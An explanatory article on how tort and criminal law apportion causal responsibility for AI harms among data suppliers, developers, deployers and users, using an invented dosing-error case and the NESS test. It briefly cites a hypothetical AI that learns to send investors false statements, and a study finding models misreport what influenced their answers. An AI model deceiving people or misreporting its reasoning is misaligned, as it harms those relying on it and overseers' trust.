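# Apportioning causal responsibility for AI harms among many contributors

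## Who contributes to an AI harm, and what the law asks about each

Apportioning causal responsibility for harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system means working out which people and companies caused the harm, which of them are legally liable, and how the liable parties divide the loss. This is difficult because an AI system is rarely the work of one firm. One company collects the data, another trains the model, a third brings it into a hospital or an office, and a doctor or clerk acts on its output. When that output leads to an injury, one or more of these parties, sometimes all, may have made a mistake.

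Most of the law that applies to AI harms is older than AI. An injured person can sue for compensation under tort law, chiefly for negligence (carelessness that causes harm), and the state can prosecute under criminal law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how English private law handles AI harms that nobody intended. The Taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice and exists to clarify how English law treats new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It concluded that existing principles are adequate, according to the summary in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). A year earlier the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, was less sure. It warned in *AI and the Law* (2025) that the duties of each company in an AI supply chain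 are "presently unclear". Both may be right, because existing principles can be adequate even if courts have not yet said how they will apply them.

### What each party controls and knows

The Law Commission lists seven steps in building and running an AI system: gathering data, training a model, designing the software around it, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower task), testing, release and monitoring. A different company can carry out each step. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) sorts the participants into six roles, including cloud companies that rent out computing power and intermediaries that process data or monitor models.

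Four roles are enough for most liability questions. The dataset builder collects, labels or sells the data. The developer trains or fine-tunes the model and releases it. The deployer puts the system into service for others, and the user gives it instructions or acts on its output. One company can hold more than one role. For example, OpenAI develops its GPT models and also deploys them as ChatGPT, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*.

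Dataset builders include web scrapers, crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and specialist labelling firms such as Scale AI. They control which examples a dataset includes and how those examples are labelled, but they usually know nothing about the person an eventual error will hurt. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, the firm that prepared the data is far removed from the patient but may still have greatly influenced the result.

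The developer decides how to train the model, what tests to run and when to release it. Every application that relies on the model can inherit a flaw introduced at this stage. In a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Tsalidis (2026) writes that developers of the most advanced models have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is safe. This is an advocate's premise, and developers with that access may still not know whether a model is safe. The Law Commission points out that a developer can test a system fully and still miss a bias in the data, and that even experts often cannot tell why a model produced a given output. Developers also have little control over where their models end up. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that if hundreds of applications use one open-source model, it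 may be unfair to blame the model's makers when one of those applications fails.

The deployer, such as a hospital, knows the setting in which the tool is used. It decides which tool to buy, which warnings to leave on and how much training its staff get, and it can stop using the tool at any time. It may have had little say over the design, and the supplier's trade secrets can keep it from inspecting the training data.

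The user comes last in the chain and knows the individual case best. A doctor using an AI system, for example, sees the patient in person but can't see what earlier contributors did. A human at the end of the chain is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The Law Commission describes automation complacency, in which the operator stops watching a system that seldom fails, and automation bias, in which the operator trusts the system over other sources of information.

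According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), it is hard to find the mistake, or often the several mistakes, behind an accident, partly because no party sees the whole chain.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for an accident may mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these meanings, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

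Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind of responsibility. It means only that something, whether a person or a storm, was a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test to decide what counts as a cause. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.

To be morally responsible, a person must have been a cause of what happened, and must have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a standard of care or respect that people owe one another. Legal responsibility means liability to punishment or to an order to pay compensation, and its conditions depend on the jurisdiction and the type of claim. Porter and colleagues add a further sense, role-responsibility, which covers the tasks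 and duties that come with a job and appears in negligence claims as the duty of care.

In ordinary cases, one of these senses can apply without another. If a doctor prescribes an overdose and a nurse gives it exactly as prescribed, the nurse is a cause of the overdose but may have done nothing wrong. The law can also make a blameless employer pay for an employee's negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Confusing the senses causes practical problems, too. NHS England, which oversees the English health service, has advised patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame.

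Liability may also fall on whoever was closest to the harm, regardless of fault. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians as potential "liability sinks". The doctor who follows a bad recommendation is the easiest person to sue and may absorb all the liability, even though the fault lay in the system. They propose tracing the causal roles and duties of everyone upstream before assigning liability to anyone.

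### What a negligence claim asks

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove separately against each defendant that it owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of the damage they suffered. In England, they must prove these elements on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. A defendant who defeats any element is out of the case before the court considers how to divide responsibility.

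American courts often take their account of duty from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which binds a court only if that court adopts it. Stapleton (2009) explains that under section 7, a party whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm presumptively owes a duty, but objects that the Restatement never defines creating a risk. Whether a party as remote as a labeller of training data presumptively owes a duty could depend on that definition. Arizona's highest court has rejected section 7's presumption.

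In England, the Law Commission thinks a healthcare provider will probably owe its patients a duty of care, but leaves open whether the data firm or the developer does. Having no direct dealings with patients does not by itself rule out a duty. The Commission cites *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a consumer who did not buy from it directly.

Breach is conduct that falls short of the care the law requires. American courts by default compare the conduct with what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* puts it. Under the *Bolam* test, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion, one that withstands logical analysis, would support what a doctor did. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on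 Liability for AI Harms* (2026), expects the test to govern the use of AI as well. A clinician may be negligent for trusting an AI tool without understanding it, and a radiologist for ignoring one that is good at finding tumours.

Some AI claims will fail because nobody breached a duty of care. The Law Commission imagines a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after an enormous number of tests without any such accident. The harm was legally foreseeable, since even a very small risk can be. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and perhaps nobody is liable.

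Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the same party had acted carefully. Clyde & Co notes that an injured patient must establish what would probably have happened with reasonable care, which may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the tool would have generated if used carefully.

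A breach can be a factual cause of harm and still be too remote for liability, a limit traditionally called proximate cause. Section 29 of the Restatement, reprinted in the lawyers' magazine For The Defense (2010), limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Someone who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks a toe. The Restatement rejects the term "proximate cause" in favor of "scope of liability", as the law professor Steenson (2023) notes, and it treats foreseeability as part of the question of breach. English courts ask whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the conduct.

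Damage means an actual injury or loss. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it, the patient has no claim in negligence, even if everyone who contributed to the error was careless. When there is damage, the liable parties divide responsibility for it, often by percentages of fault.

### Strict liability and criminal guilt

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove breach. Product liability rules require them to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In the UK, a product generally has to be physical. Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with AI inside it might qualify, while a chatbot that a clinician consults may not. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, also by Tsalidis (2026), addresses catastrophic harms from AI models. It starts from a rule of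 liability "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice", so it would drop the defect requirement too, but it would still require causation.

In a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and most offences require a state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, as well as the forbidden act. The state-of-mind requirement is hard to apply to AI. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all messages to investors, learns that false statements persuade more of them, and sends such statements with no employee reading them. In the UK it is an offence to make false statements to investors knowingly or recklessly, but a court would generally have to find that state of mind in one of the company's people, and they may not have known about the statements.

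### Why the AI system itself is never liable

No prosecutor could charge the system in that example, even though it wrote the false statements, because a defendant needs legal personality. This commonly includes the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have legal personality, and the Law Commission notes that some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. AI systems do not, so a claimant must always sue a human being or an organisation behind the system.

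Enyo Law explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's errors under English law, because vicarious liability requires a legal person who did wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses the system. In California, a 2025 statute, AB 316, stops defendants from disclaiming responsibility on the ground that an AI system acted autonomously.

Granting AI systems some form of legal personality would fill gaps in which no person is liable. It could also protect developers from liability, and a victim who won a judgment against a system with no assets would recover nothing. The Law Commission sets out the arguments on both sides without taking a position, and says it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

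Tsalidis's strict liability bill goes further, attributing every catastrophic harm from an AI model to decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it, on the grounds that the model itself cannot bear responsibility. That conclusion does not follow. If the model cannot be liable, any liability must fall on a person, but that person could as easily be a deployer or a user. The Law Commission accepts that sometimes nobody will be liable.

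### One dosing error, three versions

An invented case lets us compare the legal tests on the same facts. A hospital uses an AI system that recommends drug doses. The dataset builder mislabelled doses in the training data. The developer trained the model on that data and did not test its recommended doses against a reference table. The hospital, as deployer, switched off the alert for doses above the maximum. For one patient, the system recommended ten times the correct dose, and the doctor, as user, approved it without checking. The patient's loss was $1,000,000.

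We assume each party owed the patient a duty of care and breached it. We also set aside vicarious liability, so the hospital is not liable for the doctor's breach merely as an employer.

In case 1, any one party could have prevented the harm by taking care. Correct labels would have led to a correct dose. A test against the reference table would have exposed the error before release. The alert would have made the doctor stop and look, and a doctor who checked the dose would have caught the error even without it.

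Case 2 keeps the same data, model and hospital but has a different doctor, who checks a dose only when an alert appears and habitually dismisses alerts. The alert was off, but this doctor would have dismissed it had it been on. Changing only the doctor's habit would not have helped either, because no alert appeared. The alert being off and the doctor's habit were each enough to let the error through.

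Case 3 is the same as case 1, except that there are two dataset builders. Each builder supplied enough wrong labels to cause the tenfold error by themselves.

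## Factual causation under the but-for and NESS tests

Robertson (2009) cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the "virtual universality" of the but-for test. The test works for most accidents, and it gives a clear answer for all four parties in case 1 of the dosing error. In cases 2 and 3, however, it clears parties whose carelessness was enough to let the overdose happen. The alternatives to the test grew out of accidents like these.

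### Replacing the breach with careful conduct

A court applying the but-for test imagines that the defendant had acted carefully and everything else had stayed the same, then asks whether, in Robertson's words, the injury "probably would have been avoided".

The imagined change should be as small as possible. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, defines the negligent part of a person's conduct as the minimum change needed to make it non-negligent. The developer in the dosing case released its model without testing the doses against a reference table, so the court imagines only that the developer ran that test, not that it also bought cleaner data. The court holds other facts fixed but lets people react to the change. If it imagines that the hospital left its alert on, it has to predict what this particular doctor would have done when the alert appeared.

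Imagining that a party had never existed, rather than that it had acted carefully, can give the wrong answer in either direction. Without the developer, there would have been no AI system and no tenfold dose, so the developer would be a cause of every error its product ever made, however carefully it had worked. Without the doctor, a colleague might have been on shift who would also have approved the dose unchecked. The patient would still have suffered the overdose, so the doctor would not count as a cause, even though a check by that doctor would have prevented it.

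The table shows what happens to the patient when the court corrects one breach and leaves the others alone.

| Breach corrected | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset builder labels the doses correctly | No injury | No injury | Injury |
| The developer tests the doses | No injury | No injury | No injury |
| The hospital leaves the alert on | No injury | Injury | No injury |
| The doctor checks the dose (in case 2, stops dismissing alerts) | No injury | Injury | No injury |

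In case 1, all four breaches are but-for causes, and the test gives no way to rank them. Each party could have prevented the patient's entire $1,000,000 loss by taking care. Those amounts add up to $4,000,000, so they cannot serve as shares of the loss.

One but-for cause does not cancel another, though defendants sometimes argue as if it did. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a child who drowned, the defence lawyer twisted the words "but for" in California's standard jury instruction to argue that the claim must fail if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause. The California Supreme Court noted this problem when it rejected the instruction. In Wright's view, every careless act and omission by the defendants was a but-for cause of the drowning, and the child's inability to swim could be one too.

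### Where the but-for test fails

In case 3, correct labels from builder A or builder B alone would have made no difference, because the other's wrong labels would still have produced the tenfold dose. Neither builder is therefore a but-for cause, even though the wrong labels clearly contributed to the overdose. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when two or more factors are each enough, with the background conditions, to cause the harm.

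In case 2, the hospital can argue that its alert would have been useless because this doctor would have dismissed it, while the doctor can argue that there was no alert to dismiss. Neither breach is therefore a cause of the harm under the but-for test.

The patient still has someone to sue, because the dataset builder and the developer are but-for causes in case 2, and the developer, the hospital and the doctor are but-for causes in case 3. But some of those parties may be insolvent or owe no duty, and those who do pay will want the others to contribute.

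Whether the doctor in case 2 is a but-for cause also depends on how the patient describes the breach. If the breach was the habit of dismissing alerts, the harm would have happened even without it. But if the breach was approving the dose without looking at it, the doctor is a but-for cause, because a doctor who read the dose would have seen the error. A well-advised patient would therefore allege the failure to check. Case 2 covers the harder situation, in which the patient can prove only the habit.

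One possible repair to the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, consider a man who has drunk a fatal poison and dies of a gunshot just as the poison takes effect. He would have died without the shot, but he would not have bled as he did, so perhaps the shot was a but-for cause of that particular death. But the same reasoning would make a passer-by a cause, because the passer-by exerted a tiny gravitational pull on the bullet and the death would have differed slightly without it. The problem would be worse for AI, because each example in a training set can slightly alter the numbers inside a model. A sufficiently exact description of an output could therefore make every supplier of data a cause of it.

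### The NESS test

An older idea in philosophy suggests a better repair. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people infer causation from regular sequences of events rather than perceiving it directly. In the nineteenth, John Stuart Mill added that an effect normally follows from a set of conditions, such as the spark, fuel and oxygen that a fire needs, and that different sets can be enough for the same effect.

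The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought this idea into law in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Wright developed it from 1985 under the name NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, even ardent critics have called it the "new supplement to the but-for test for the twenty-first century".

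A court can apply Wright's test in three steps. It first lists conditions that together were enough to cause the harm, including the breach but excluding any competing factor. It then removes the breach from the list. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the breach is a candidate cause. Finally, the court checks that every condition on the list actually occurred, not merely that it would have occurred if events had gone differently.

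Checking whether the listed conditions are still sufficient without the breach keeps irrelevant facts from counting as causes. Suppose that someone who carelessly started a fire was wearing a pink ribbon. A list of conditions sufficient for the fire is still sufficient if the ribbon is added, but it is also sufficient without the ribbon, so the ribbon was not a cause.

The NESS test and the but-for test give the same answer where only one set of conditions could have produced the harm. In Case 1, that set contains the wrong labels, the missing test, the disabled alert and the unchecked approval, along with background facts such as the patient's need for the drug. If any one of the four breaches is removed, the set no longer leads to an overdose.

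### Two fires and two dataset builders

*Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (Wisconsin, 1927) is a standard illustration of how the tests differ. Two large fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property, and either fire would have done so alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause, a result Wright calls absurd. Under the NESS test, a court lists fire A with the oxygen, the fuel along its path, the absence of heavy rain and the fact that the property was still standing when the fire arrived. Fire A was a cause because these conditions were sufficient to destroy the property without fire B, but would not have been sufficient if fire A were removed from the list. The same reasoning shows that fire B was also a cause.

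Case 3 works the same way. A court lists builder A's wrong labels with the developer's decision to train on them, the missing test, the disabled alert and the doctor's unchecked approval, but leaves out builder B's labels. The list is sufficient because builder A's wrong labels were enough on their own to produce the tenfold error. Without them, nothing on the list would make the model recommend the wrong dose. Builder A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is builder B. Wright calls such factors duplicative causes.

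The result changes if one fire reaches the house first. Suppose fire A burns the house down an hour before fire B arrives. Fire B would have been enough to destroy the house, but it is not a cause, because any sufficient list that includes it must also include a house still standing when it arrives, and the house had already burned down. Fire A pre-empted fire B by causing the harm before fire B could. Similarly, builder B would not be a cause of the overdose if it had delivered its faulty labels after the developer finished training the model.

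Jane Stapleton has proposed an alternative, the targeted but-for test. The court mentally removes other factors one at a time, looking for a point at which the outcome could still happen but would depend on the factor being examined. If two hunters carelessly shoot someone at the same moment and each wound is fatal, the court removes one hunter's shot and finds that the death then depends on the other's. The test handles case 3 easily. Wright's main objection is that it cannot recognise pre-emption. In his example, Bob poisons Mary's tea, but Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. If the court removes the shot, Mary's death depends on the poison, so Bob would count as a cause of a death he only attempted to bring about.

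### Many small contributions

The NESS test also covers harm from many contributions that were each too small to matter alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904), 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench made a neighbour's land useless. The court called each mill's discharge "merely nominal", but held that all the defendants had caused the injury.

Wright explains the result by supposing that it took *N* discharges to spoil the land, where *N* is well above 1 but below 26. Any one mill's discharge, combined with *N* − 1 of the others, is just enough to spoil the land, and without that mill's discharge the rest of the set is not enough. Every mill therefore passes the NESS test, although none was a but-for cause and none could have done the damage alone.

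A dataset can have the same structure. Suppose that 20 contractors each supply 1,000 wrong labels, and that a model recommends tenfold doses if it is trained on at least 12,000 of them. If one contractor had labeled carefully, 19,000 wrong labels would have remained, so no contractor is a but-for cause. Each contractor is a cause under the NESS test, because its 1,000 labels are a necessary part of a sufficient set that includes 11,000 from the others.

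The contributions do not have to be equal. If 15 units of sewage were needed and one mill discharged 15 while another discharged 11, the smaller discharge was neither necessary nor sufficient. It still completes a sufficient set with 4 of the larger mill's 15 units. Wright defends dividing the larger discharge this way because it is true that the mill discharged "at least" 4 units. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who supplied five more wrong labels to the dataset is also a cause of the overdose, because those five complete a sufficient set with 11,995 others.

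### Brakes that nobody applied

Case 2 is harder than the fires because both competing factors are failures to prevent harm. The nearest precedent is *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Alabama, 1928). A car rental company carelessly failed to discover or repair bad brakes, and the driver who rented the car carelessly failed to apply them and hit a pedestrian. Working brakes would not have helped because the driver never tried to use them, and trying to brake would not have helped because the brakes were bad. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause of the accident.

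Other American courts have decided similar cases the same way, finding that the party that failed to provide the safeguard was not liable. Wright cites *Weeks v. McNulty* (Tennessee, 1898), in which a hotel had no fire escape and the guest never looked for one, and *Rouleau v. Blotner* (New Hampshire, 1931), in which a driver allegedly failed to signal before turning across the path of another driver who was not looking. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Baker* (Louisiana, 1987), a manufacturer supplied inadequate fireplace instructions to a carpenter who read none of them.

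These decisions match most people's intuitions but are difficult to derive from the NESS test. Wright first tried to derive them in 1985, arguing that the driver's failure to brake belonged to a sufficient set that did not include the bad brakes, whereas bad brakes have an effect only if somebody tries to use them. He later admitted that this argument was "too brief and cryptic". A reader could seemingly swap the two failures and prove the opposite.

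Wright's fuller explanation in 2001 relies on the order in which the steps of a safeguard occur. Braking begins when the driver presses the pedal, so if the driver never presses it, the defect in the brakes has no effect. The failure to brake therefore pre-empts the failure to repair, even though the company's carelessness came earlier. Wright calls this causal priority, to distinguish it from order in time.

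When neither safeguard depends on the other, both failures are causes. Hart and Honoré imagined a fire that two people could have prevented only if each had turned off a different switch, and neither did. The switches work independently, so neither omission pre-empts the other.

An American court that followed *Saunders* in case 2 would probably hold that the disabled alert was not a cause of the overdose. The alert resembles the brakes, and a doctor who would have dismissed it resembles the driver who never braked. *Rouleau* is an even closer match, because a turn signal is also a warning. The hospital would avoid liability, and the doctor's habit of dismissing alerts would be a cause.

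Yet Wright's own reasoning can support the opposite result. A driver has to press the pedal before the brakes matter, but an alert has to appear before a doctor can dismiss it. If the process begins with the alert, the hospital's failure comes first in the causal order, and the doctor's habit of dismissing alerts never came into play. The NESS test also counts only conditions that actually existed. The driver in *Saunders* did fail to brake, and the oncoming driver in *Rouleau* was not looking, but the doctor in case 2 never dismissed an alert for this patient. The doctor seems to have the better argument when an alert appears on the screen unprompted, while the hospital seems to have the better argument when staff have to open a separate page to find it.

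### Objections to the NESS test

Fumerton and Kress regard Wright's work on causation as the most successful of its time, but argue that it cannot explain pre-emption without circular reasoning. In their example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port. Another collapsed bridge further upstream would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright holds that the upstream collapse was not a cause, because it could delay the ship only if the ship reached it.

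Fumerton and Kress reply that the upstream collapse does belong to a sufficient set. The bridge was down, the ship was below it and there was no other route. Given the laws of nature, these facts guarantee that the ship would not arrive, so the upstream collapse is a cause on the plain wording of the test.

Wright could avoid this by requiring the set to be sufficient in a causal sense, not merely to guarantee the result. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun guarantee a particular height for the pole, but the shadow does not make the pole that tall. However, the definition of "cause" would then depend on already knowing which relations are causal, which Fumerton and Kress call "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

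Wright had discussed the criticism with them before either article appeared, and he tightened his wording in response. He answered that he had always meant causal sufficiency, in which the conditions lead to the result and not the reverse, and every element of the relevant causal law has actually occurred. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give a fuller defence based on Mill. On this view, a causal law is a regularity that people have learned from observation and that has no exceptions. It must also belong to the smallest and simplest consistent group of regularities that can explain all natural events. They argue that these conditions protect the account from the standard counterexamples to Hume's theory.

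If Mill's definition succeeds, it answers the charge of circularity by identifying causal laws without using the word "cause". It does not settle every case of pre-emption, because someone still has to decide which law describes the events. This rarely matters to a judge, who can see without a theory of causal laws that a fire arriving an hour after a house burned down did not destroy it. It matters more in disputes like case 2, where people can reasonably disagree about the steps by which a safeguard works.

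Another objection is that the NESS test requires a set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm, but some events may be random, so that no set of earlier conditions was enough. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element happens to decay. Planting it doesn't guarantee an explosion, yet if it explodes, whoever planted it plainly caused the explosion. The but-for test correctly identifies the planting as a cause. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary time bomb, set to go off ten minutes later, the house would have blown up anyway, and neither test would identify the random bomb as a cause. AI models whose outputs are partly random raise a related problem of proof.

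The test also produces many causes. When a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the collision also required that nobody else was monitoring the switchman. Fumerton and Kress point out that Bill Gates could have been doing so and was not, but they do not think this defeats the test. A court considers only breaches of a legal duty, which excludes Gates, and the rules on proximate cause exclude many of the remaining candidates. The freelancer who supplied five wrong labels is harder to exclude, because supplying them may well have been a breach.

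### Sufficient and trivial causes in the Restatement

The first two Restatements of Torts used the phrase "substantial factor" to handle cases like the two fires. Under section 432(2) of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965, negligence could be a substantial factor if two forces were "actively operating" and each was sufficient by itself to cause the harm.

Wright shows how much this wording left out. Suppose a chain can hold 200 pounds. Bob carelessly lets a link rust, so the chain can hold only 150, and Carol carelessly hangs 220 pounds on it. The chain breaks at the rusty link. Neither breach was a but-for cause, because 220 pounds would have broken the chain even without the rust, and the rusty chain would have broken even under a permitted load of 200. Section 432(2) would not have covered Bob or Carol, because rust is not an active force. AI accidents could easily take this form,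 for instance if a model has a hidden defect and a deployer also uses it beyond its stated limits.

The relevant volume of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, dropped the "substantial factor" test. Wright and Puppe welcome its separation of "factual causation" from scope of liability. Section 26 adopts the but-for test. Section 27 adds that if several acts occur, and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each is a factual cause. The commentary extends this rule to sets of acts, so it covers polluters like the 26 mills.

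Both dataset builders in case 3 are factual causes under section 27, because each builder's errors would have been a but-for cause if the other had labelled its data correctly. Taken literally, section 27 might also cover the hospital and the doctor in case 2. The disabled alert would have been a but-for cause if the doctor had heeded alerts, and so would the doctor's habit of ignoring them if the alert had been on. That reading conflicts with *Saunders*, and before applying the section a court would have to decide whether one omission had pre-empted the other.

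Under section 36, harm falls outside the scope of a person's liability if their negligence makes only a trivial contribution to a set of causes that counts under section 27. The freelancer therefore remains a factual cause but does not have to pay. This protection applies only to overdetermined harm. If the dataset had contained exactly 12,000 wrong labels, including the freelancer's five, the model would have stayed below the threshold without those five. The freelancer would then be a but-for cause, and section 36 would be no defence, however small the contribution.

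Wright does not expect juries to work through the full NESS test. Under his proposed instructions, jurors apply the but-for test first and stop there if there is no competing cause. If there is one, they ask whether the breach was sufficient independently of it and, as a last resort, whether the breach was part of how the injury actually happened. Wright's later paper, *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts "made aware of it" increasingly do too. Wright is the test's chief advocate, and his wording implies that some courts have not yet heard of it.

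### Material contribution and the Taskforce statement

English courts also begin with the but-for test, but under the doctrine of material contribution they can sometimes treat a more than trivial contribution to the harm as a cause even if it doesn't pass that test. The leading case is a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources at work, only one of which was the employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had materially contributed to the disease.

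The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed the doctrine in its legal statement of 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chaired the Taskforce at the time, according to Fountain Court Chambers. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the expert group that supported the work, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it began with a subcommittee formed in December 2024. Six barristers drafted the text, and the Taskforce held a public consultation before completing it. The statement does not cover data protection, intellectual property or the use of AI by public authorities.

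The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court. It proposes no reforms and, as quoted in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), "is not intended to be legal advice". But Whittaker says that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, on cryptoassets in 2019 and digital securities in 2023. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that this one will also be persuasive. Its standing is probably closer to a respected textbook's than to a judgment's.

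The Taskforce sees no general obstacle to using the but-for test for AI. According to Mills & Reeve, it thinks that in many cases a tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. It accepts that opaque systems can make causes hard to establish, but considers this no worse than the difficulties courts face elsewhere. It deals separately with the *Fairchild* exception, which concerns gaps in scientific evidence.

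The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) added a discussion of material contribution to the final version of its legal statement. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, note that courts have so far used the doctrine mainly for industrial disease and clinical negligence. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" against applying it to AI, and points out that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally.

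The conditions for using the doctrine are less clear. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives two conditions, that there are several wrongdoers and that the damage would not have happened but for their combined actions. The first condition fits poorly with *Wardlaw*, where one employer was at fault for some of the dust and nobody was at fault for the rest. Mishcon de Reya describes a stricter condition, that no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm.

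The Taskforce's example does not seem to fit that stricter version. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, two waste plants, one relying on human employees and the other on an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. Suppose that the river becomes harmful above 100 units. If each plant discharges 60, either could have prevented the harm by discharging nothing, so both are ordinary but-for causes and the claimant needs no special doctrine. If each discharges 120, neither is a but-for cause, but each is sufficient alone. With only two plants, both cannot be unnecessary and insufficient at the same time. With three plants discharging 60 units each, any two are enough to cause the harm, and no single plant is either necessary or sufficient.

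The choice of condition would decide case 3 in an English court. Careful labelling by both builders would have prevented the overdose, so they meet Mandagere's conditions. Under the stricter version they fall outside the doctrine, because each supplied enough wrong labels to cause the error alone. It would be strange to excuse a builder because its breach was serious enough to cause all the damage alone, so a court has good reason to prefer the broader version.

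Material contribution relaxes the link required between a breach and an injury, but the patient must still prove a breach. Neither version would therefore help a patient whose injury came from bad data that nobody was careless in producing. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) raised this problem in its response to the draft statement, asking for more guidance on causation where AI errors cause harm "without obvious human fault". It gave defects and bias in training data as examples.

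## Proving causation when a model is opaque or random

Any causal test requires knowing how the AI system would have behaved under other conditions. The three versions of the dosing error take that behavior as given, but a real patient would have to prove it. This would be difficult because the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and it may answer the same question differently each time.

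The opacity may matter less than it seems. Courts decide cases about human error without understanding the neuroscience behind it, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Courts can likewise judge a model by its behaviour. The patient needs evidence of how that behaviour changes when one thing about the system changes.

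### Logs and repeated runs

The simplest evidence is a log. In the dosing case, a good log would show the patient's details as the doctor entered them, the version of the model, the dose it recommended and whether the alert was on.

Whether a log exists depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If customers use the model through an API, an online connection to the developer's servers, the developer can record every use. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can run a copy in private, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

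An expert who has a log and the same version of the model can replay the accident. The expert enters the same patient's details 1,000 times and counts the wrong doses, then changes one thing, such as an instruction the hospital had added, and repeats the test. This takes little effort because the model stays the same. The test can't show what a doctor would have done on seeing an alert, so the court would still have to judge that from testimony and the doctor's past behaviour.

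Asking a model what influenced its answer is a poor substitute for rerunning it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared models' statements about what they had relied on with reruns showing which suggestions had influenced the answer. In 59% of the training examples where a suggestion had been influential, the model's statement listed nothing. One model also made the opposite error before it was trained for the task, mentioning the suggestion in 21% of the cases where it had made no difference.

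### Retraining with correct labels

The direct way to test whether the dataset builder's breach caused the accident is to retrain the model with correct labels. Replaying the accident with the existing model cannot test this, because the wrong labels have already shaped that model.

A careful builder would have supplied the right doses rather than left them out, so deleting the wrong labels doesn't quite test what a court wants to know. Researchers usually study deletion or reweighting, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also rewrites the same influential examples, which is closer to the court's question.

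Randomness makes the result harder to interpret. Training typically starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so training twice on identical data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this effect by retraining small models on many random subsets of their data. For an image classifier, the variance between reruns on the same data was typically 3.43 times the variance from changing the data. For two language models, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39. If an expert retrains the dosing model once and gets the right dose, the improvement might be due to chance, so the expert should train several models on each version of the data.

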